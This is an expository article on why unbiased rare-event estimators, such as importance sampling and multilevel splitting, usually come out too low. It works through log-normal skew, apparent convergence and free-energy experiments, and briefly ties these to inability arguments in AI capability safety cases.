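# Why unbiased rare-event estimators usually come out too low

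## What does it mean for a rare-event estimate to be unbiased?

In statistics and computer simulation, rare-event estimation means estimating very small probabilities, such as the chance that radiation gets through a shield, two aircraft come too close, a data buffer overflows, or a self-driving car crashes. Such a probability usually can't be calculated from a formula, so engineers simulate the system many times with random inputs and estimate it from the results. The estimate is random, so repeating the whole procedure can give a different one. The procedure is an unbiased estimator if the average of its estimates over infinitely many independent repetitions equals the true probability.

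An unbiased estimator can come out too low nine times in ten, provided that the tenth result is high enough to make up for the other nine. This happens easily when the probability being estimated is small. It matters most for inability claims, meaning claims that a system cannot do something or does it with at most a stated small probability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, for example, sets out how to argue that an AI system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats such a claim as a one-sided test of whether the true success rate lies below a threshold. The claim therefore needs an upper bound on the success rate, which an estimate that usually comes out too low does not provide.

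### Direct simulation

The obvious way to estimate a probability p is to simulate n independent trials and report the fraction in which the event occurs. Each trial adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the fraction equals p on average. This holds for every n, even n = 1.

The problem is the fraction's spread. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), but the absolute size of that number means little when p is small. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if the true value is 0.5, but it is ten times the true value if that is 0.0001. The useful measure is the relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value. For direct simulation, it is √((1 − p)/(np)), which is very nearly 1/√(np) for small p.

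The product np is the expected number of hits, meaning trials in which the event occurs. Accuracy therefore depends on how many hits the simulation collects. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 hits. That requires a million trials if p is 1 in 10,000, and 100 million if p is 1 in a million (Biondini, 2015, *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*). This 10% is one standard deviation, so roughly three in ten such estimates still miss the true probability by more than 10%.

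Two families of methods address this problem, and *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) still divides the field into these two. Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulation so that the event becomes common. Splitting keeps the probabilities unchanged and concentrates computing effort on the simulated paths that are getting closer to the event.

### Importance sampling

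Write f(x) for the original probability of an outcome x, g(x) for its probability under the changed distribution, and A for the set of outcomes that count as the event. Then, summing over the outcomes in A,

p = Σ f(x) = Σ g(x) · [f(x)/g(x)].

The second step only multiplies and divides by g(x), but it gives the sum a new reading. The ratio f(x)/g(x) is the weight of the outcome. The right-hand side is the average, under the changed distribution, of a quantity that equals the weight when the event happens and zero when it does not. So one can draw from g, record the weight of every hit and a zero for every miss, and average the records. The result is unbiased because the identity is exact. (For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.)

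The identity requires only that g give a positive probability to every outcome in A that is possible under f. If g leaves some of these outcomes out, the estimator is biased. A tiny positive probability satisfies the condition, but if g gives part of A only a tiny total probability, almost no simulation of ordinary length will sample that part.

Biondini illustrates the method with 100 tosses of a fair coin and the event of at least 85 heads, which has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. In 100,000 direct simulations, no sequence had more than 75 heads. Biondini then loaded the coin to land heads 70% of the time, so about 40 sequences in 100,000 should reach 85 heads. A sequence with exactly 85 heads has a weight of (0.5/0.7)⁸⁵ × (0.5/0.3)¹⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and sequences with more heads have smaller weights. Averaging the weights gives an estimate with a relative error of about 17%. Direct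 simulation would need more than 10¹⁴ trials to be as accurate.

How well this works depends on the choice of g. The ideal g is the original distribution restricted to the event. Every draw is then a hit with a weight of exactly p, so the estimate has no error. But constructing this g requires already knowing p. A poor g can make the estimates more spread out than in direct simulation, even though the estimator is still unbiased.

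### Splitting

Splitting began in nuclear physics, in work on particles passing through a shield. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999), in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, trace it to a 1951 description by Kahn and Harris, who split a particle in two whenever it entered a more important region and gave each copy half the original weight.

The modern version starts from a progress score, a function that measures how close a simulated path is to the event, and a series of thresholds on that score, the last of which is the event itself. If a path has to pass every threshold to reach the event, then

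p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

where pₖ is the probability of reaching threshold k for a path that has reached the one before. None of these factors need be small. The simulation launches N paths, called replicas, and counts the number R₁ that reach the first threshold. It discards the others, copies the survivors at random until there are N replicas again, and lets each copy continue with fresh random numbers towards the second threshold. After the last stage the estimate is the product of the fractions that advanced, (R₁/N) × (R₂/N) × … × (Rₘ/N). If no replica survives some stage, the estimate is zero.

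The product of the fractions is right on average, even though the fractions depend on one another because the replicas in each stage descend from the survivors of the previous one. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) proves this by induction. Another argument uses the product of the fractions so far, multiplied by the surviving replicas' average probability of reaching the event. Neither copying survivors at random nor simulating another stage changes this quantity on average. It starts at p and equals the estimate at the last threshold, so the estimate equals p on average.

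Splitting can require far less computation than direct simulation. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider a probability of 10⁻²⁰ broken into 20 stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of success and 1,000 replicas. Their variance formula gives a relative error of about 42% with 20,000 path segments, while direct simulation would need more than 5 × 10²⁰ trials to match it. They call this setting oversimplified because it treats the stages as independent and equally hard, and in practice the method's performance depends heavily on the progress score. However, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) proved in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that a version that sets its own thresholds as it runs is unbiased for any progress score and any number of replicas. They also warn that bias is only one part of the error, and that splitting is known for an "apparent bias",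 in which typical results are too low even though the estimator is unbiased.

### Mean, median and skew

From here on, a run is one complete execution of an estimation procedure, such as a set of n direct trials or all the stages of a splitting simulation. Each run yields one estimate. The mean of an estimator is the average of its estimates over infinitely many runs. Its median is the value that half of those estimates fall below and half fall above.

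The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal. In a right-skewed distribution, which has a long tail of large values, the mean is usually higher than the median, because a very large value raises the mean in proportion to its size, while the median depends only on how many values lie on either side of it. Estimates of small probabilities are prone to right skew because they cannot fall below zero, so an underestimate is off by at most 100%, but an overestimate can be ten or a thousand times the true value.

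The simplest example is direct simulation with too few trials. If the event has probability p = 1/10,000 and a run has 1,000 trials, the expected number of hits is 0.1.

| Hits in the run | Estimate | Share of runs | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.48% | 0 |
| 1 | 10 times p | 9.05% | 0.905 p |
| 2 | 20 times p | 0.45% | 0.090 p |
| 3 or more | 30 times p or more | 0.015% | 0.005 p |

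The last column sums to p, apart from rounding, so the estimator is unbiased. Its median is zero because fewer than one run in ten gives a nonzero estimate. Every nonzero estimate is at least ten times p, so no run gives an estimate close to p.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories each carried out one such run on the same system. About 905 would report that the event never happened, and the other 95 would report a rate at least ten times too high. Pooling their data would give a million trials with about 100 hits, enough for a good estimate. Unbiasedness describes the average over many runs, so it is of little help to a single laboratory that has to act on its own result.

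Importance sampling can also produce estimates of exactly zero. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that if the expected number of hits under the changed distribution approaches c as the problem gets harder, the probability of a zero estimate approaches e⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, that limit is again 90.5%. For direct simulation, the relative error goes to zero only if np grows without limit.

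### Right on average, close, or balanced

An unbiased estimator does not necessarily land close to the truth in a typical run. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines closeness separately, requiring that the probability of the estimate missing p by more than a fraction δ of p be at most some small ε. The 1,000-trial run fails this requirement for any δ below 1, because it is certain to miss by more than that fraction.

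Readers may also take "unbiased" to mean that a run is as likely to come out too high as too low. That is a separate property, called median-unbiasedness. *Median-Unbiased Estimators* (Birnbaum, 1964) tabulates how far ordinary frequency estimates depart from it. At 0.1 expected hits, the paper's figures show the estimate falling below the truth 90.5% of the time, which agrees with the example above. At 100 expected hits, the imbalance is less than three percentage points either way.

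An estimator can be balanced, meaning about as likely to come out too high as too low, without being close to the truth. If each run is lengthened to 7,000 trials, the expected number of hits is 0.7. Then 49.7% of runs return zero and 50.3% return too high a number, and the mean estimate is still exactly p. But the smallest estimate above zero is 1/7,000, which is 43% more than p, so every run is off by at least 43%. With a million trials, the estimator is unbiased, just as it was with 1,000, but it is also balanced to within a few percentage points, and most runs land within 10% of p.

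A biased estimator can also be close to the true value. Lévy shows in *Is unbiasing estimators always justified?* that in many cases a simple modification of an unbiased estimator introduces some bias but brings the results nearer to the true value. In the 1,000-trial example, always estimating zero without running the simulation would give a mean squared error of p², about a tenth of the unbiased estimator's. Nobody should do this, but it shows that knowing an estimator is unbiased tells us little about the quality of a single run, and that squared error is a poor guide when being too low is the error that matters.

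It is therefore a little odd that "unbiased" is defined by the mean. Birnbaum suspects that the habit goes back to seventeenth-century arguments about fair prices. If a method of valuing goods is right on average, buyers and sellers who use it repeatedly each get fair value in the long run, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Galileo was already pointing out that astronomers and surveyors are in a different position, because for them an overestimate and an underestimate need not be comparable. The same is true for anyone who wants to know whether a probability is small enough to ignore, since a tenfold overestimate in one study does not help a person who relied on an estimate of zero in another.

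People usually compare small probabilities by order of magnitude, which means by their logarithms. Taking logarithms preserves median-unbiasedness, as Birnbaum notes, because it does not change which runs are above the truth and which are below. It does not preserve unbiasedness in the usual sense. Suppose an estimator returns a tenth of p in nine runs out of ten and 9.1 times p in the remaining one. Its mean is exactly p, but its logarithm is on average too low, by the equivalent of a factor of about six. The low estimates are also hard to notice. A reader who sees a zero after 1,000 trials may at least ask whether 1,000 was enough, but this estimator never returns zero, and a tenth of the true value looks like any other estimate.

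## Why do most runs of an unbiased estimator come out too low?

Importance sampling and splitting can behave much like the invented estimator that returns a tenth of p nine times in ten. Both methods multiply many random factors together, and such a product usually has a long tail of large values. The resulting skew makes the estimator look biased, although its mean is still right. This happens even when the simulation has no mistakes and the runs cover every distinct way the event can happen.

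### Products of random factors

A splitting estimate is a product of fractions, one for each stage. In importance sampling, the weight of a simulated path is a product with one factor for each random step, because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm of such a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If these terms are numerous, independent and similar in size, their sum is roughly normal by the central limit theorem, almost regardless of how the individual terms are distributed. A product whose logarithm is normal is called log-normal, so the estimate or weight is then roughly log-normal. *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* (Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou) lists this mechanism as a common source of log-normal quantities in physics.

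Biondini's coin, loaded to land heads 70% of the time, shows how strong the effect can be. Each head multiplies the weight by about 0.71, and each tail by about 1.67. The weights average exactly 1 over all sequences of 100 tosses, because that average is the total probability of all sequences under the fair coin. A typical sequence, with 70 heads, has a weight of about 0.00027. About 98% of sequences have a weight below 1, and the other 2%, those with 60 heads or fewer, contribute about 98% of the average.

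Biondini's estimate still had a relative error of just 17%, because it used only the sequences with at least 85 heads, whose weights differ much less. The accuracy of an importance-sampling estimate depends on how much the weights vary among the draws that hit the event.

The skew tends to get worse as paths get longer. The QuantEcon lecture *Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* draws sequences of T numbers from a distribution that rarely produces values near zero, and weights them to match a uniform distribution. The expected weight is exactly 1 for every T, but in simulations with 10,000 sequences, the average weight was 0.98 for T = 1 and 0.60 for T = 10. The tail in this example is even heavier than a log-normal one, and the weights have infinite variance. A better sampling distribution makes the variance finite, but each additional number still multiplies the mean squared weight by about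 1.234, so the variance of a single sequence's weight is 66 at T = 20 and about 36,000 at T = 50.

### The log-normal law

Suppose that one run returns the estimate

p · exp(σZ − σ²/2),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Here σ is the log-scale spread, the standard deviation of the estimate's natural logarithm from run to run. The term −σ²/2 has to be there. The average of exp(σZ) is exp(σ²/2), so an estimator with normally distributed logarithms can be unbiased only if those logarithms centre on ln p − σ²/2.

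The median estimate, at Z = 0, is p · exp(−σ²/2). A run's estimate falls below p when σZ is less than σ²/2, that is, when Z is less than σ/2. This happens with probability Φ(σ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

The runs above p supply a share Φ(σ/2) of the mean, which equals the fraction of runs that fall below p. If 84% of runs are too low, for example, the other 16% supply 84% of the mean. Each value z contributes to the mean in proportion to its probability density times the estimate it produces. The normal density is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and multiplying it by exp(σz − σ²/2) gives exp(−(z − σ)²/2), which is the same bell curve moved up by σ. The share from runs above p is therefore the probability that a normal variable centred on σ exceeds σ/2, which is Φ(σ/2).

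| σ | Relative error | Runs below p | Median estimate | Share of the mean from runs above p | Highest runs that supply half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131% | 69% | 0.61 p | 69% | top 16% |
| 2 | 730% | 84% | 0.14 p | 84% | top 2.3% |
| 3 | 9,000% | 93% | 0.011 p | 93% | top 0.13% |

The relative error in the table is √(exp(σ²) − 1). At σ = 3, the median estimate is about 1% of the true probability. About one run in 740 gives an estimate at least 90 times the true value, and these runs contribute half of the mean. A set of 100 runs has an 87% chance of including none of them.

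The scatter of the results does little to reveal the underestimate either. As Romeo and colleagues note, about 68% of log-normal values lie within a factor of exp(σ) of the median. Once σ exceeds 2, this whole range is below p. At σ = 3 it extends from about 0.0006 p to 0.22 p, so a reader who took it as the range of plausible values would wrongly rule out p.

The log-normal shape is an approximation. Any positive unbiased estimator that varies has an average logarithm below ln p, because the logarithm curve bends downwards. The share of runs that come out low, however, depends on the shape of the distribution. The central limit theorem gives a less accurate approximation in the far tail than in the middle, and when σ is large the mean depends mostly on the tail. A splitting run with fixed thresholds can also return exactly zero, which has no logarithm. It therefore helps to have a case where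 the exact distribution is known.

### Splitting in the ideal case

One version of splitting replaces a single replica at a time. It starts N replicas and records the highest progress score that each one reaches. It then discards the replica with the lowest maximum and adds a new one that gets past that score. It repeats this until every replica has reached the event. After J replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/N) to the power J.

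In the ideal case, each new replica's maximum score is drawn independently from the maximum scores of all possible paths that score higher than the discarded replica. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) calls this assumption a severe limitation, since a simulation can rarely make such draws exactly. But the assumption allows an exact calculation.

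We can measure a path's progress by h, the negative logarithm of the probability that a path gets at least that far. On this scale, a path starts at 0 and the event lies at ln(1/p). The probability that a path gets beyond h is exp(−h), so its maximum h is exponentially distributed with mean 1. Because exponential variables have no memory, the further distance a path covers after passing any given level is also exponential with mean 1. The lowest maximum among N replicas is therefore on average 1/N above the starting level, and once the algorithm has replaced that replica, the same problem starts again from a higher level. The discarded maxima are like random arrivals at a constant rate of N per unit of h, so the number that occur before ln(1/p) has a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/p).

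The method is unbiased. For a Poisson variable J with mean λ, the average of sᴶ is exp(λ(s − 1)). Setting s = 1 − 1/N and λ = N · ln(1/p) gives exp(−ln(1/p)), which is p. Using s² in place of s gives the mean square of the estimate, so the relative error is exactly √(p^(−1/N) − 1). A log-normal estimate has the same relative error if σ² = ln(1/p)/N. The logarithm of the method's estimate also has a variance of about ln(1/p)/N, because each of the J replacements lowers it by about 1/N and J has variance N · ln(1/p).

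For p = 10⁻¹⁰, the Poisson law gives the following results.

| Replicas N | Approximate σ | Mean number of replacements | Relative error | Runs below p | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 230 | 300% | 78% | 0.30 p |
| 100 | 0.48 | 2,303 | 51% | 59% | 0.90 p |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 23,026 | 15% | 53% | 0.99 p |

With ten replicas, 22% of the runs account for 78% of the mean. Even so, about 240 simulated paths typically give an estimate within an order of magnitude of a probability of one in ten billion, while direct simulation with 240 paths would almost certainly return zero. In the ideal case, reducing the skew also takes little extra computation, because σ² grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For a probability of 10⁻²⁰, ten replicas would give a median of about 0.09 p, and doubling the number of replicas would bring σ back to 1.5.

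A normal approximation hides the skew because it is symmetric and would put half of the runs on each side of p. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela proved in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that if p stays fixed while N grows, the estimates approach a normal distribution with mean p and standard deviation p · √(ln(1/p)/N). This also holds if the algorithm replaces several replicas at a time, as long as their number stays fixed. But they warn that the speed of convergence is unknown and may depend on p. For p = 10⁻¹⁰ and N = 10, the normal approximation would put about a quarter of the estimates below zero, although estimates can't be negative. The approximation only makes sense when N is much larger than ln(1/p), which is 23 here.

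Estimates from real splitting runs are usually more spread out than those from ideal runs, because the ideal progress score ranks each state by its probability of reaching the event, which is normally unknown. Cérou, Martel and Rousset (2022), in *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting*, show that for other scores, when N is large, the variance is the ideal variance plus a term that measures how much paths with the same score differ in their remaining chance of success. Much of this term can come from a few lucky paths that reach a given score with a much better chance than the rest. The term is never negative, so the ideal spread is a lower limit for large N. It can be very large when two routes to the event share one progress score.

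### Particle estimates of normalising constants

Particle methods, which statisticians use to follow hidden or changing systems, lead to the same law. A particle method carries N random samples through n steps. At each step it weights every sample by how well it fits that step, and tends to copy samples with high weights and drop those with low ones. (These weights are not the probability ratios used in importance sampling.) The product of the n average weights estimates a normalising constant, such as the likelihood of a series of observations under a model, or the probability that a particle survives n steps in a medium that may absorb it. The survival problem closely resembles splitting, with elapsed time as the progress score.

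If the number of steps n is fixed and the number of samples N grows, the estimates become normally distributed and converge to the true value. Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet (2013), in *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants*, proved that when n grows too, with n/N approaching a constant α, the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches a normal distribution with mean −αs²/2 and variance αs², where s² measures the variance that each step contributes. This is the log-normal law with σ² = αs². The spread does not shrink as n and N grow together, so doubling the number of steps requires doubling the number of samples to keep the skew the same.

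Pitt and colleagues had conjectured this result and supported it with simulations. Bérard and colleagues point out that the link between the mean and the variance is unsurprising, because the estimator is unbiased for every n and N. Their proof assumes that the weights stay within fixed positive limits and that the influence of the process's past decays exponentially fast. Splitting violates the first condition because it gives discarded paths a weight of zero. If a process has separate routes, the influence of the route it took may also decay very slowly. The theorem therefore makes a log-normal shape plausible for splitting but doesn't prove it.

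### Averaging several runs

Averaging the estimates from M independent runs divides the variance by M, so the relative error becomes √((exp(σ²) − 1)/M). Reducing it to 10% takes 172 runs if σ = 1, about 5,400 if σ = 2 and about 810,000 if σ = 3. In general, M has to be much larger than exp(σ²) for a small relative error.

The skew of the average also fades slowly as you average more runs. For σ up to about 1, Romeo and colleagues treat the average of M log-normal values as log-normal too, replacing σ² with ln(1 + (exp(σ²) − 1)/M). With σ = 1, averaging ten runs raises the median from 0.61 p to about 0.92 p and lowers the share of results below p from 69% to about 58%.

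When σ is much larger, the few highest runs make up most of the sum, and this approximation becomes inaccurate. *Improving free-energy estimates from unidirectional work measurements* (Palassini and Ritort, 2011) derives formulas for how far the logarithm of the average falls below ln p in expectation. The shortfall is σ²/2 for a single run. When M = exp(σ²/2), their formula gives a shortfall of ln 2, which corresponds to half the true value. Between these two points, they found that a power of M fits simulated data fairly well. For σ = 3, their power law puts a typical average at 0.011 p for one run, about 0.18 p for ten and 0.5 p for 90. For σ = 5, reaching half of p would take about 270,000 runs.

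More runs do not remove the apparent bias if one summarizes them by the median, or by averaging the logarithms of the estimates and exponentiating the result. Under the log-normal law, both summaries converge to p · exp(−σ²/2). Adding half the variance of the logarithms to their average would correct it if the law held exactly, but a small departure from the law can leave a large error.

In splitting, one run with many replicas is more accurate than the average of several small runs. For p = 10⁻¹⁰ in the ideal case, averaging ten runs of ten replicas each gives a relative error of 95%. One run with 100 replicas simulates about the same number of paths and has a relative error of 51%. The larger run reduces the error in each factor before multiplying. When small runs multiply noisier factors, their estimates have a long tail, and it depends on chance whether averaging evens it out.

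### Free-energy averages

The best experimental evidence comes from physical chemistry, where researchers want to know the difference in free energy between two states of a molecule. Free energy determines, among other things, how stable each state is. An experimenter can force the molecule from one state to the other and measure the work W, which varies from trial to trial. An equation named after Christopher Jarzynski relates these measurements to the free-energy difference ΔF:

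average of exp(−W) = exp(−ΔF),

with all energies in units of the thermal energy kT. A single trial thus gives an unbiased estimate of exp(−ΔF), which takes the place of p. If W is normal with standard deviation σ, the estimate is log-normal with log-scale spread σ. The dissipated work, meaning the work in excess of ΔF, then averages σ²/2. Because a low average of exp(−W) corresponds to a high ΔF, the skew leads to free-energy estimates that are typically too high.

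Jarzynski's *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* distinguishes the typical trials, which an experimenter usually sees, from the dominant ones, which contribute most to the average. The dominant trials look like a film of the reverse process played backwards. For example, when a piston rushes into a box of n gas particles and halves the volume, it normally hits about half of the particles. If it rushed outwards instead, it would leave most of them behind and hit hardly any. Played backwards, that expansion shows the piston moving in through empty space, because all the particles are already in the other half. Trials like this dominate the average for compression. Each has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so with only 30 particles the experimenter would need about a billion trials to see one.

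More generally, Jarzynski estimates that the number of trials needed grows as the exponential of the average work that the reverse process dissipates. When the work is normally distributed, this number is exp(σ²/2), the same M at which Palassini and Ritort's formula gives half the true value. *How many trials should you expect to perform to estimate a free-energy difference?* (Yunger Halpern and Jarzynski, 2016) refined the estimate by letting the experimenter choose a tolerance that defines which trials count as dominant.

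For very large σ the change is abrupt. *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim, 2011) gives the remaining shortfall on the log scale as a fraction of the shortfall from one trial. This fraction is (1 − √(ln M/ln M₍c₎))² below the critical number of trials, M₍c₎ = exp(σ²/2), and zero above it. So if the critical number is 10¹², a thousand trials still leave a quarter of the one-trial shortfall. At moderate σ the change is more gradual, and the shortfall is larger than this formula gives.

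In 2003, Gore, Ritort and Bustamante had already described the decline as a power of the number of trials. *Dissipation and adhesion hysteresis between (010) forsterite surfaces using molecular-dynamics simulation* (2021), a study of the forces between mineral surfaces, cites their rule and notes that reducing the bias might require far more simulated trajectories.

Palassini and Ritort tested the theory on DNA hairpins, short strands that fold back on themselves. In each experiment, they used optical tweezers, which hold a tiny bead in a laser trap, to unfold and refold a hairpin about 200 to 1,000 times. Measuring the work in both directions gave them a more reliable value of ΔF to compare with the estimates from one direction. For a hairpin that dissipated about 4 kT in each direction, the estimates from either direction alone converged on this value. For another that dissipated about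 14 kT each way, the free energy estimated from 289 refolding cycles was still off by 5.1 ± 0.6 kT, which means the exponential average was about 160 times too low.

For the second hairpin, correcting the shortfall by half the variance left errors of 4.3 kT for unfolding and 2.9 kT for refolding, because the work was not quite normally distributed. A correction based on the shape of the distribution's tail agreed with the reference value, within its statistical error, from as few as five cycles. But for a hairpin with more dissipation and a clearly non-normal tail, the result depended heavily on the assumed tail shape. The dominant work values were too rare to measure, so the fitted curve could not be checked there.

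These averages rise unevenly towards the true value as trials accumulate. *Fluctuation theorems with optical tweezers* (2025), a tutorial with its own measurements, shows that most repetitions hardly change the exponential average, while a few rare ones make it jump.

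## How can an estimate settle on the wrong value?

The free-energy averages jumped every so often when a rare trial occurred, but an importance-sampling estimate can be just as wrong while looking steady. This is called apparent convergence. It happens when the event can come about in several distinct ways, or routes, and the changed distribution almost never produces one of them. The running mean then settles on the combined probability of the other routes, and its error bar shrinks around that too-low value.

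### An event with two tails

Let X be a standard normal variable, and let the rare event be that X is above 4 or below −3. The upper tail has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower tail 1.35 × 10⁻³, so the true value is 1.38 × 10⁻³, and the lower tail accounts for 98% of it. Suppose an analyst knows only about the upper tail and draws from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The weight of a draw x is exp(8 − 4x). The estimator is unbiased because this distribution gives every part of the event a positive probability.

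In a run of 10,000 draws, about 5,000 land above 4, with weights of at most exp(−8), or 0.00034. The estimate comes out near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 44 times too low, yet the error bar looks normal. On the upper tail, the mean square weight is exp(16) · Φ(−8), or 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5.5 times the square of the mean. A single draw therefore has a standard deviation of 2.1 times the mean, and the average of 10,000 draws has a standard error of about 2%. A 95% interval would run from about 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the true value is some 2,000 standard errors above it.

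A draw lands below −3 only if it falls at least seven standard deviations below the sampler's centre, which has a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹². Its weight is then at least exp(20), or 4.9 × 10⁸, and averages about 10⁹. Multiplying the probability by the average weight gives 1.35 × 10⁻³, exactly the missing part, so the mean stays correct. About one run in 78 million contains such a draw, and that run produces an absurd estimate of more than 48,000 for the probability. These runs contribute 98% of the estimator's mean.

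If the analyst lets the simulation continue, the running mean stays on its plateau. After a million draws it is typically within 0.2% of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the extra computation has only made the wrong answer look more certain. Getting a draw below −3 takes 780 billion attempts on average. That would take nine days at a million draws per second, or about 25,000 years at one draw per second, which is not slow for a simulation of an engineered system.

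If that draw comes about when expected, it raises the running mean by about 10⁻³ in one step. The reported relative error, which had shrunk to a few parts in a million, jumps to nearly 100% because that one draw now accounts for almost the whole average. The mean then falls slowly until another such draw raises it again. Reducing the true relative error to 10% would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ draws with importance sampling, but only about 72,000 with direct simulation. Even 10,000 direct trials would have produced about 14 hits and a relative error of 27%, so the analyst would have done much better without importance sampling.

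### Why the error bar stays small

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The paper covers safety tests for systems such as self-driving cars, whose failures testers cannot work out by analysis. The theorem concerns estimating the probability that a standard normal X is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, using a sampler centred on γ. The example above has γ = 4 and k = 0.75.

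They show that the true relative error grows exponentially as γ increases. (They define relative error as the variance of one draw divided by p², which is the square of the usual ratio, but this does not affect the conclusion.) The lower tail contributes exp(γ²) · Φ((1 − k)γ) to the mean square weight. If k is below 1, that quantity grows while p² shrinks. If k is above 1, it has to be compared with p², which falls roughly as exp(−γ²), and the ratio grows roughly as

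exp(γ² · [2 − (k − 1)²/2]).

The bracket is positive when k is below 3. Above 3, draws in the lower tail are so rare that even their very large weights no longer dominate the variance.

The theorem also shows that if the number of draws n grows no faster than a power of γ, the estimate is almost always close to the probability of the upper tail alone. The chance that it differs from that probability by more than a fraction ε is of order γ/(nε²). The relative error calculated from the draws is at most of order n², except with a probability below 1/2ⁿ. It therefore grows no faster than a power of γ, while the true relative error grows exponentially.

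The usual standard error of an average of non-negative numbers cannot exceed the average, so the reported relative error of an importance-sampling estimate cannot exceed 100%. In the two-tail example, the true relative error of a 10,000-draw run is about 20,000, or two million per cent, so no set of 10,000 draws could have given an accurate estimate of the error.

The theorem covers two cases. When k is below 1, the estimate misses the more likely tail, and the shortfall gets worse as the event gets rarer. Doubling both thresholds, to 8 and −6, makes the estimate 1.6 million times too low. When k is above 1, the estimate misses only the less likely tail, whose share of the probability vanishes as γ grows, so the estimate becomes nearly right even though its variance explodes.

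Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, work out what a poor sampler estimates when it has too few draws. They study averages of many random numbers and let the number of draws grow exponentially as the event gets rarer. If the number of draws grows too slowly, the run has no hits and returns zero. At a faster rate, the estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event, the part of the target that the sampler can reach with that many draws. The weights in that part may all be moderate, so the sample variance looks reliable.

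Estimating the whole event takes roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the relative entropy between the ideal sampler and the one in use. To compute D, take the logarithm of the ideal sampler's density divided by the other's, and average it over draws from the ideal sampler. In the two-tail example D is about 27, so the estimate takes about 5 × 10¹¹ draws, which is close to the average of 7.8 × 10¹¹ draws needed to get one in the lower tail.

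### The older counterexamples

Large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how rare events happen, identifies the most likely way for an event to occur. A natural method is to shift the sampling distribution towards it. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) proved that this method can fail. The variance can shrink more slowly than that of direct simulation, increase as the event gets rarer, or be infinite. In all their examples the event can happen in more than one way, and they repair the estimator by giving weight to the less likely paths.

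When the routes to the event are known, the problem is easy to fix. In the two-tail example, an analyst could draw each sample from a normal distribution centred on either 4 or −3, chosen with equal probability. With 10,000 draws, this mixture gives the right answer with a relative error of about 2.7%. The standard advice is therefore to include every "dominating point", which is roughly the most likely point in each separate region of the event.

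### Does missing a minor route matter?

Bai and colleagues argue that this advice is often too cautious, partly because following it can take so long. When they tried to estimate the probability that random noise makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit, finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there may be many more.

They object more fundamentally to using variance as a criterion. The usual guarantee comes from Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance of missing p by more than δp is at most the variance of one draw divided by nδ²p². A small variance is therefore enough for accuracy, but it isn't necessary, because a draw that will never occur in any real experiment can still make the variance enormous.

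Suppose the lower threshold in the two-tail example is −10 instead of −3. The lower tail now has a probability of 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which is negligible next to the 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ being estimated, and the chance of a draw landing there is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Yet this tail raises the true relative error of a 10,000-draw run from 2% to about 3,000%.

Bai and colleagues therefore propose judging an estimator by how close its results are likely to be at a moderate sample size, one that grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. They call it strongly efficient in this sense if the estimate gets arbitrarily close to p with high probability as the event gets rarer, and weakly efficient if the relative shortfall or excess stays below 100%. They prove that strong efficiency holds under three conditions:

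- the covered part of the event makes up nearly all of its probability;
- the sampler is efficient, in the ordinary variance sense, for that part;
- a run is unlikely to contain any draw from the rest.

They show that for events governed by large deviations theory, it is enough to aim at the most likely dominating point, or at all of the most likely ones if several tie.

Choi and Glynn also distrust variance as a way to rank estimators. In their own two-tail problem, the sampler aimed at the likelier tail can have infinite variance. Ranking by variance would then put direct simulation ahead of it, although the sampler often does better in practice. They think the better choice can depend on the computing budget and the required accuracy.

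The experiments by Bai and colleagues support them, though some do so less directly than they first appear to. In the clearest one, they reran one of Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples, where the event is that the average of m random numbers is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The numbers have a mean of 0.5, so the upper tail is more likely. A sampler aimed only at that tail has a mean square that grows without limit as m increases. Even so, with 10,000 draws, its estimates hardly differed from those of an estimator that covered both tails. The sampler did miss the lower tail, where none of ten million draws landed, but that tail held only 0.8% of the probability at m = 10 and a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at m = 100.

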